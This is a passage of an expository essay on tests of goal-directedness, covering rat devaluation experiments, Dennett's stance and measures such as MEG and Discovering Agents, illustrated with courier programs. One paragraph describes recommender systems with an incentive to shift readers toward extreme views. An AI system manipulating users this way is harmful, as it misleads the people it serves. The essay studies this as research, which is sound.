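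In one of several replies, Ryan Wasserman and David Manley suggested that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. Salmon and strange shadows then become minor exceptions in the cat's case. Tugby notes that this proposal faces a triviality worry of its own. As a definition it does seem incomplete, because "suitable" has to mean something other than "the cases where it works". An experimenter can avoid this circularity by choosing the range of disturbances in advance and reporting how often the system coped, though her result holds only for that range.

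Tugby himself explores a different reply, which is not to reduce goals to anything else. On this view, goal-directedness is a real property, or power, of certain complex systems, and the counterfactuals are only symptoms of it. The bird has the power to kill even if shadows always spoil its aim. Tugby concedes that it isn't clear how this would work for goals that are impossible to achieve. The view also doesn't solve the practical problem, because we still have to find out which power a system has by seeing what it does under varied conditions.

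Okasha prefers to explain goal-directedness by a system's inner states. On this view, a crouching cat may be after a mouse because some inner state represents a mouse and helps produce the crouching. This explanation also covers hunts that fail and goals that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how very simple goal-directed systems could literally represent anything. Okasha answers that representation needn't be conscious, though he is unsure whether the idea extends to processes such as a tadpole growing into a frog. If goal-directed systems turn out to share no inner feature, he thinks, "goal-directed" may just be a name for whatever strikes people as purposeful.

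Behaviour can mislead on this point. The hunting spider *Portia* makes long detours that take it out of sight of its prey, as if it had studied the ground and planned a route. But Okasha cites experiments showing that it chooses its direction from moment to moment, using a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its view.

### Making the food worthless

Psychologists faced the same question about rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it expects food and wants it. Or, as Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1911) implied, the reward might simply have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, in which case the rat needs no idea of what pressing is for. The rat presses the lever either way, and for most of the twentieth century psychologists had no good way to tell which explanation was right.

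Outcome devaluation is the test that settled the matter. Nelson (2006) describes the early versions in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson let rats press a lever for sucrose pellets. The rats earned 50 pellets with every press rewarded, then 50 more with about one press in nine rewarded. Some of the rats were then given the pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they developed an aversion to the pellets. The other rats also became ill, but not after eating pellets. Finally, all the rats had access to the lever again, but it delivered nothing.

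The lever had to be empty because a rat that received pellets could have tasted something disgusting and learned on the spot to press less. With no pellets, the illness could affect pressing only if the rat combined two things it had learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets did press less than the others, so for them, at least, pressing depended on whether they still wanted the pellets.

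Feeling unwell or having less appetite might also make an animal press less, so later experiments often give each rat a choice. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that earned different foods, and they ate their fill of one food before the test. Neither lever delivered food during the first five minutes of the test, and the rats pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less than the other, a difference that a general loss of interest wouldn't explain.

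Whether an animal performs an action less as soon as its reward is devalued can depend on the action's place in a sequence. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, with half the rats learning each order. After one session with a sugar solution as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ on the first action.

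In a second experiment, every rat was ill straight after the sugar, and the half that tasted it again before the test did reduce the first action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that an animal often has to experience the food as unpleasant before disliking it can affect actions further removed from eating. They attribute the immediate fall in the second action to a more automatic influence of the nearby reward. If they are right, a drop in responding isn't always a sign of a goal. However, Robert Rescorla found that rats reduced their pressing without tasting the food again, so the point is not settled.

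### From action to habit

A rat's lever pressing can stop depending on whether the rat wants the outcome. In 1982 Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500 before making the pellets unattractive. When the lever delivered no pellets, the 100-pellet rats pressed less than their controls, while the 500-pellet rats pressed as much as theirs. Both groups pressed less once the pellets returned, so the 500-pellet rats disliked the pellets as much as the 100-pellet rats did. Their dislike did not affect their pressing until they received pellets again. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the same pattern in a task where different signals called for different levers.

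Psychologists call pressing of this kind a habit. Nelson describes an experiment by Adams that counts against simple repetition as the cause. Rats that earned only 100 pellets by pressing also formed the habit when they were given enough free pellets, while the levers were out of reach, to match the total received by the 500-pellet rats.

The schedule of rewards also affects how soon habits form. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets a pellet after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a certain time, and pressing faster brings little extra. Interval schedules produce habits sooner. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that habits form when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A rat that presses at the same rate every day never finds out what happens when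 it presses less.

This would explain some results that seem to contradict Adams. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla found that rats still responded to devaluation after long training, but their rats had several actions and foods available, and switching between them may have kept the connection noticeable. Nelson found that habits appeared as rats settled into a stable rate of pressing. Changing the schedule or the size of the reward disrupted that rate, and the rats again pressed less for food they no longer wanted.

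A second test, contingency degradation, leaves the food attractive but weakens the link between pressing and getting it. The experimenter can do this by delivering free food whether or not the rat presses. In the most extreme version, pressing delays the food. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which rats could press two levers for pellets and had already earned either 120 or 360 from each. The experimenters then began to deliver a sugar solution about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers postponed it. Rats with less training learned to leave that lever alone, while rats with more training kept pressing it.

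Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to the value of the outcome and to whether the action causes that outcome. Okasha thinks the causal requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new pattern of cause and effect. Kenton and co-authors later used a similar requirement as a causal test for AI agents.

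An animal that fails these tests may still know what its actions lead to. Nelson cites experiments in which researchers temporarily switched off a small region of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, and the rats began to respond to devaluation again. The rats had still known what pressing the lever produced, but something had kept that knowledge from guiding their behavior.

### Stored values and models

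Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has a matching distinction. A model-free controller stores a single number for each action in each situation, summarising how well that action has turned out there. A model-based controller stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and combines the two when it chooses an action.

In a hypothetical experiment, a rat can press a lever for sucrose, worth 10 to it, or pull a chain for grain, worth 6. After long training, a model-free controller has stored 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain. A model-based controller has stored which food each action produces and how much each food is worth. Both controllers press the lever.

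The experimenter then makes sucrose worthless, away from the lever. The model-based controller changes one entry, the value of sucrose, from 10 to 0. At the next choice it calculates 0 for the lever and 6 for the chain, so it pulls the chain. The model-free controller still has 10 for the lever and 6 for the chain, because nothing has happened at the lever to change those values, so it presses the lever.

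A common rule for updating stored values is

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

When the lever delivers nothing, the reward is 0 and the stored value falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9. After five unrewarded presses, the model-free controller switches to the chain. The stored value would fall in the same way for a control rat that still likes sucrose, since it gets no sucrose either, so the experimenter compares the two groups and doesn't just wait for pressing to decline. If the lever does deliver sucrose, the value stays at 10 for the control rat and falls for the rat that no longer likes it, which is the pattern Adams found after 500 pellets.

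Contingency degradation gives a less clear-cut result. Suppose pressing brings sucrose half the time, for an average value of 5, and waiting brings nothing. If the probabilities then change so that pressing cancels the sucrose and waiting brings it half the time, a model-based controller stops pressing as soon as it has learned the new probabilities. A model-free controller must first lower its old value for pressing, but it eventually stops too because rewards keep arriving during the test. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore only be slow to learn.

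The model can pass the devaluation test with only two entries, one linking the lever to sucrose and another for the value of sucrose, without searching through long sequences of actions. And model-free training can still produce a planner, as it did with the Sokoban agent.

### A new route or a new value

Tests of persistence and plasticity change the route to a goal without changing the goal's value, so they detect whether a system can find another route. Most tests of plan revision in language-model agents are of this kind. Outcome devaluation leaves the route open but removes the outcome's value, so it detects whether the action depends on that value. Contingency degradation is an intermediate case, in which the goal keeps its value but the usual action no longer helps to achieve it.

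The courier with the map could be good at getting around obstacles and still fail a devaluation test. Suppose the customer cancels the order before the van leaves, and the firm's records show it. If the program looks up the value of the delivery before each trip, it will find a value of 0 and stay at the depot. If its programmer hard-coded the instruction "find the shortest open route to 12 Mill Lane", it will set off anyway, and drive around a flood to deliver a cancelled order. A program with one recorded route and a check for cancelled orders would stay at the depot that day, but on any other day it would stop at the first barrier.

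## Judging a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour

Outcome devaluation starts from a guess about which outcome the animal wants. When nobody has a good guess, it would help to compare every goal a system could have and find the one that best fits its behaviour. Utility functions seem suited to this because they can rank any outcome above any other, but whatever the system does, some utility function will fit it.

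### A utility function for every behaviour

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to a simple recipe for finding such a function. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system earns 1 at every step, and anything that acted differently would earn less, so the system maximises U perfectly.

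For the courier that replays a recording, U rewards each recorded turn. When workmen close High Street and the van stops at the barrier, U gives 1 to stopping too, and it would have given 1 to reversing if the van had reversed. Nobody can work out what U rewards at the barrier without already knowing what the van does there, so someone who learns only that the courier "maximises utility" can't predict whether it will stop, turn or go home. "It maximises the chance that the parcel reaches 12 Mill Lane" does rule something out, because it is false of a van that sits at the barrier while Station Road is open.

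Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that its preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry. A trader can take it through all three swaps, leaving it with the fruit it started with and three pennies less. A very capable agent should not be exploitable in this way, so it should look like a utility maximiser, and some people concluded that it would therefore pursue goals.

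That last step fails if the preferences can be about whole histories. An agent that trades in circles may prefer histories with a lot of trading, in which case it has lost nothing it cares about. A robot that twitches at random also maximises some utility function, and no trader could exploit it. One critic replied that training would remove such odd preferences, since a system graded on later outcomes scores worse if it runs in circles. That is a decent reason to expect goals, but it comes from how people train AI rather than from the theorem.

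One way to repair the idea is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on the system's actions. A function can then reward a delivered parcel but can't reward a left turn for its own sake. This helps a good deal but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the van keeps a log of its route, the log is part of the world, so a function can still reward a particular route by rewarding the log that records it. The restriction also excludes some real aims, such as delivering the parcel without breaking the speed limit.

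In *Comment on Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal Directed Behaviour*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. A utility function is useful when it explains the behaviour better than the mechanism does. The contrived function for the first courier contains the whole recording, so it is at least as complicated as the mechanism it is supposed to explain.

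### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett's intentional stance is one of three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that the thing works as it was designed or evolved to. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. Dennett attributes goals to a system when the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better, or with much less effort, than the other two.

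The design stance works best for the courier with the recording. Anyone who knows that it replays a recording can predict every turn and the stop at the barrier, whereas assuming that it wants to reach Mill Lane leads to the wrong prediction there. The courier with the map is easier to predict from its goal. Someone who knows that goal but has never seen the courier's code can see that the bridge is flooded and predict that it will probably take the ring road.

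*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One of AlphaGo's networks plays well even without looking ahead. The description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a mechanical description of that network, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

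The AlphaGo network also shows how much the intentional stance differs from a cognitive criterion. When it runs without search, the network does not compare plans, yet it is very natural to describe it in terms of goals.

Dennett's account leaves "better" undefined. It doesn't specify how many errors a goal-based prediction may make, or how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter explanation. People also adopt the intentional stance too readily. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. About a page of rules predicts what it will do, but users quickly became attached to it. A usable version of Dennett's criterion has to compare predictions without relying on human judgment.

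### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues do this with probability theory. They call a system a device if its behaviour follows from a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if it follows from a goal. They begin with even odds, work out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

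The test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. It can face 24 situations and respond to each in four ways, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent wants one of the four balloons and knows the grid. At each step it takes a best move with some fixed probability and otherwise makes a mistake. The calculation averages over all the devices and, separately, over all the agents' goals and error rates.

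The table shows surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability under each description. Lower is better, and a gap of 6.9 means one description makes the behaviour about a thousand times as probable as the other.

| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
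| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | probably device |

The triangle that follows walls is a good test because the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains its behaviour, even though it seems to want to avoid them. The triangle that took a roundabout route still counts as an agent, since the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because the analysis allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its surprise was 92.1 when treated as an agent, which was worse than when treated as a device.

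The method can favour one description of a system even when neither predicts its behaviour well, as happened with random movement. Giving each of the four possible moves an equal probability produces a total surprise of 138.6 over 100 moves, and both descriptions did slightly worse than that. Because the method has to divide all the probability between the two descriptions, it still gave 92% to "device".

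On an ordinary day, the same reasoning favours the goal even for the first courier, which is replaying a recording. Suppose the route to Mill Lane passes ten junctions with three exits each, and the town has 400 addresses. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible recordings, so with equal weights the right one starts with a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the goal of reaching 12 Mill Lane starts at 1 in 400. Both predict an ordinary day perfectly, so the goal stays ahead by about 148 to 1. The method can identify the first courier only on a day when something goes wrong, as it does at the barrier. If an agent makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred, each moment that the van waits while Station Road is open divides the goal's odds by about a hundred. After two such moments, the recording leads by about 70 to 1.

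The result also depends on which devices the observer considers and how heavily the observer penalises each explanation. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version in which the devices include every possible program, with shorter programs more probable. Some of those programs are interpreters that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of an interpreter, so the evidence can favour "agent" only up to a fixed limit. Penalising programs for their running time weakens this effect, but because agents' planning is not penalised, everything may then start to look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the answer is subjective, because the system's behaviour does not determine which penalties to use, although two observers who use the same ones will agree.

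### What an equally good policy would cost

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, uses description length differently. Kosoy asks how long any program would have to be to do as well as the system does. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of beliefs about the world ζ such that, for every policy π′,

if E[U | π′, ζ] ≥ E[U | π, ζ], then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

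The condition on the left selects the policies that do at least as well as π by the standard of U, in a world like the one ζ describes. K, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. K(π′) is therefore the number of bits needed to specify a rival policy. On the right, K(U) is the number of bits needed to specify the goal, and D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the number needed for the beliefs, measured by how far they depart from a default ζ₀ that includes every computable world and favours simple ones. The remainder, g, is the number of bits that any equally good policy needs beyond the goal and the beliefs.

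This definition rules out Shah's contrived function. The policy π does as well as itself, so it is one of the policies π′, and g can't exceed K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ). Specifying one recording out of 59,049 takes about 16 bits, and so does specifying a utility function that rewards exactly that recording, so g is at most about zero. (The definition ignores the fixed overheads of real programs, which would swamp numbers this small.) The penalty for beliefs, D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), closes a second loophole. Without it, one could attribute to the courier a simple wish to avoid disaster and a belief that every turn not on the recording leads to one.

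Kosoy at first thought that program length alone couldn't work, because a short general search program can find the best policy once it is given a goal and some beliefs. A second version of the definition therefore also counts running time, memory and the computing that went into building the policy. Kosoy then realised that the simpler version does make sense, because the default beliefs cover so many possible worlds that no computer could search them all.

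Goal-directed intelligence measures both having a goal and being good at reaching it. If two policies earn their scores with the same goal and beliefs, the higher-scoring one achieves more expected utility. A clumsy agent that cares only about one outcome would score below a skilful one. The couriers would probably all score poorly, since each can cope with just one town. Because the definition concerns the policy and not the program behind it, a complete table of detours gets the same score as a map search that makes the same choices.

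Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives a later variant, which looks for the interpretation of a policy that best balances how well the policy does by the proposed utility function against how contrived the interpretation is. Kosoy reads the result as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* holds that a utility function can be inferred from behaviour alone for strongly agentic systems, while granting that there is no natural way to ascribe one to a rock. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that such inference is essentially impossible. The mathematics is unfinished. Kosoy's first conjecture that an ideal agent's utility function is more or less unique turned out to be false as stated, though a revised one may hold. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so these definitions are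 more useful for proving theorems than for testing a system.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) defines a quantity that people can calculate, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The suspected utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

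To judge how well the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour, we need to know what a mouse with that goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues imagine one mouse for every level of success, from the best possible to the worst, because a single mistake would refute the prediction that the mouse always goes to the cheese. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It might succeed 80% of the time on both sides, or always on the left and only 60% of the time on the right. From the policies with the same expected utility, the researchers choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, because this adds no assumption beyond the level of success. In this example, they choose the policy that does equally well on both sides, which has an entropy of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for the policy that does better on the left.

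Together these imaginary mice form the maximum entropy policy set. In a single decision like this one, they all follow the formula

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

where EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin. As β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably, and a negative β makes it run away. A success rate of 0.8 corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.69, because the formula then gives 2/(2 + 0.5).

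MEG is the best score that any member of the set achieves when it predicts the real system:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers every decision the system makes, n is the number of actions available at each, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm measures the accuracy of the goal-based prediction, and the second measures the accuracy of guessing at random.

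For the mouse, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, it is perfectly predictable, so the best prediction scores 0 and MEG is 0.69. If it moves at random, MEG is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0.

A success rate of 80% gives only 28% of the maximum MEG, because MEG measures evidence and each run of an unreliable mouse provides little of it. The evidence accumulates over repeated runs. For example, 16 successes in 20 runs are about 47 times as probable for a mouse with this goal and this degree of rationality as for a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin.

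### What MEG guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the MEG score stays the same if every utility is multiplied by a constant other than zero or has a constant added to it. This matters because the numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. If β were fixed at 1, the goal-based prediction for the perfect mouse would have an accuracy of −0.13, and doubling all the utilities would raise it to −0.018, even though the mouse and its preferences are the same. Letting β vary removes the effect, because the best β for the doubled utilities is half the original one.

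MEG is never below 0, and random behaviour scores exactly 0. The maximum score is the sum of ln n over the system's decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if it always takes the best action and each decision has only one best action. At ten junctions with three exits each, the maximum is 10 × ln 3, or about 11. Larger problems allow higher scores, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

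The third property is that a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. The mouse can't affect the weather, so it scores 0 for any weather goal, even if its movements happen to match the weather well.

Because the first property allows multiplying by −1, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese, the same as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this odd result on the grounds that perfect avoidance is no more accidental than perfect pursuit. They add that anyone who dislikes it can give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

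If the utility function is unknown, one can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as every function of some chosen variable. When the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases are really different: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care.

An agent's intermediate steps towards a goal normally vary with circumstances. The courier with the map crosses the bridge on most days but not during a flood, so it may look only weakly directed at crossing the bridge. However, a further theorem shows that if a system can influence the final outcome only through some intermediate one, MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the final one.

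Suppose that the courier can affect a customer's mood only by delivering on time or late, and that the customer is happy 90% of the time after a prompt delivery and 30% of the time after a late one. Any courier that maximises happiness also maximises a function that assigns 0.9 to a prompt delivery and 0.3 to a late one. Every utility function over the customer's mood can be converted in this way into one over delivery times, so any behaviour that can be predicted from a goal about the final outcome can also be predicted from a goal about the intermediate one. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an evaluator needn't look arbitrarily far ahead, because an agent with a goal for next week will also look goal-directed about tomorrow. However, this also means that MEG can't always show which of the two outcomes an agent cares about for its own sake.

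### From one decision to many

Most systems make long series of decisions. A Markov decision process is the standard model of this, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the current action. To predict an agent there, MacDermott and colleagues work backwards from the last step and give each action a value:

Q(s, a) = E[ utility now + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s′, a′)) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available in it. An ordinary planner would use the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm. The logarithm is a smoothed version of that value and gets closer to it as β grows. The predicted policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), as it did for the mouse.

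The last step is to find the best β. The researchers show that the accuracy of the prediction changes with β at a rate equal to the utility that the real system earns minus the utility that the predicted one earns. The algorithm therefore raises β when the real system earns more than predicted and lowers it when the real system earns less. For the mouse, β = 0 predicts a utility of 0, but the real utility is 0.6, so β goes up. At β = 1 the prediction is 0.76, which is too high, and the two match at β = 0.69. Accuracy has a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at the wrong value. For a perfect agent the best β is infinite, so the algorithm approaches the true score without reaching it.

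When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a small neural network and adjusts the network and β together. This search may not find the best values, so its result is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal square is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

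In one experiment, researchers made a good policy worse by adding random moves. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50% and then 70%, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2 and then almost to 0. With the utility function left open, it fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.1. Both declined as they should, but MEG for the true reward started surprisingly low, far below both the 26.1 and the 37.8 that a fully optimal policy scored for the true reward in the other experiment. This is probably because MEG models a rational agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent that moves at random steps off the cliff as readily as it wastes a move, so it doesn't look like an agent trying to avoid the cliff. The rule used in *Agents and Devices* treats all mistakes alike, so it would penalise this policy less.

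The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. The researchers trained an optimal policy for each version. MEG for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. When more policies can reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. When the utility function was left open, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because each optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal than the designers had set. In the one-square version, this open search averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, which suggests that it sometimes missed the best explanation.

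These environments are tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large ones. It also requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, so recordings of a system's behaviour aren't enough.

### What the score depends on

A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables the evaluator looks at. A mouse that always runs left, and gets the cheese half the time, scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese and 0.69 for the goal of ending up on the left. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions, as in Shah's recipe. MEG avoids this only because the evaluator can leave the actions out of the goal.

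A language model's actions are the words it writes, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring MEG over its text would reveal little. An evaluator would have to choose something the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a user changes their mind. If the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low. A low MEG therefore means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, and somebody has to decide where to look for more. This is one reason Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any formula can determine whether a system is goal-directed without a model of social practice.

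MEG also covers only the situations that the system meets. On ordinary days all three couriers make the same turns, so all three get the maximum score for delivering the parcel, including the one that replays a recording. This happens because MEG compares the goal with chance, and the replayed turns fit the goal far better than chance would. The comparison in *Agents and Devices* does include a recording as an alternative explanation, but it too needed the barrier to give the correct result.

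Rare failures hardly change the score. If each junction is a choice between two exits with equal stakes, a courier that never goes wrong scores 0.693 per junction, and one that goes wrong at one junction in a thousand scores 0.685. If the flood causes that one mistake, the courier with the table of detours looks almost as goal-directed as the courier with the map. Conversely, MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places.

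They suggest two ways forward. One is to measure MEG for utility functions defined over a neural network's internal activity. The other is to calculate the score in situations that the experimenter has deliberately changed, in the spirit of a causal test by Kenton and co-authors. A goal that merely happened to fit the old situations would then stop predicting well. Closing the bridge on purpose, and counting only the days on which it is closed, would distinguish the courier with the map from the one with an ordinary table, but not from one with a complete table.

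## Judging a system by whether it adapts when its actions have different effects

Closing the bridge on purpose shows how a courier drives in a situation missing from its ordinary record. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

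Kenton and colleagues use the rock example to criticise *Agents and Devices*, which compares explanations of what a system actually does. They object that a system can act optimally by accident. They also point out that a system with only two possible behaviours provides very little basis for such a comparison, because either behaviour already has a short description. But a system with two options can still adapt, as the one in their main example does.

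### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

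| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes will go left in the second and third cases, while a mouse that merely runs right will go right in all four.

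The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables, which take a value each time the experiment runs. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. For the choice, this is the mouse's policy; for the position, the chance that the mouse slips; and for getting the cheese, the chance that the cheese is on the right.

If the experimenter picks up the mouse after it has chosen and puts it on the left, she changes an object-level variable, and the mouse can't prepare for that. If she makes the ice more slippery for a long series of runs, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it and choose differently. To find out which mechanisms respond to which, she changes one variable and sees whether another changes while everything else is held fixed. In this example, the mouse's policy responds to changes in both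 the ice and the cheese, but neither of those responds to changes in anything else.

So far the mouse might want the cheese, or it might care about its position for some other reason. To find out, the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. She also stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position, for example by carrying it to a random square whatever it chooses. If its choice still varied with the location of the cheese, the mouse would be reacting to the cheese without regard to what the choice could achieve. If the mouse passes both checks, the experimenter labels its choice a decision and the cheese a utility, meaning something the mouse values for its own sake.

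Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right labels under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents choose the best available policy after every intervention. The overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted would violate this assumption, as would any agent that learns slowly. The experimenter must also be able to change each mechanism at will, which is feasible in a simulation but rarely outside one.

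The method is still useful as a thought experiment. Systems that recommend articles might push readers towards extreme views, because extreme readers' clicks are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the reader predicts, and a causal diagram suggested that this would remove any incentive to change the reader's opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that whether it does depends on where the model comes from. If developers train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. The policy would then be adapting to how readers' opinions shift, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

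### Whose adaptation counts

Suppose someone tests the couriers by closing roads and reporting each closure to the programs in whatever form they accept. The courier with the recording accepts no reports and drives the same route, so it fails. The courier with the map finds a new route whenever one is still open. The courier with the table changes its route when High Street is closed but not when the bridge is. The procedure counts a policy as responsive if even one intervention changes it, so a table with a single useful row seems to pass.

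A stricter test is to make the turns irrelevant to where the van ends up. Suppose a car transporter will carry the van to Mill Lane whatever turns the program picks. The third courier's map can represent this by having every exit from the depot lead straight to Mill Lane. A closure further along High Street then makes no difference to the third courier's search. The table cannot represent the transporter, so it still responds to the closure by choosing Station Road, even though the turn no longer affects where the van ends up. A table that covered every closure would do the same.

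But the table's author chose the detours for their effects, and would have written different ones for a different town. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same issue with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They also count the training process of a typical reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces, because that policy would change only with retraining.

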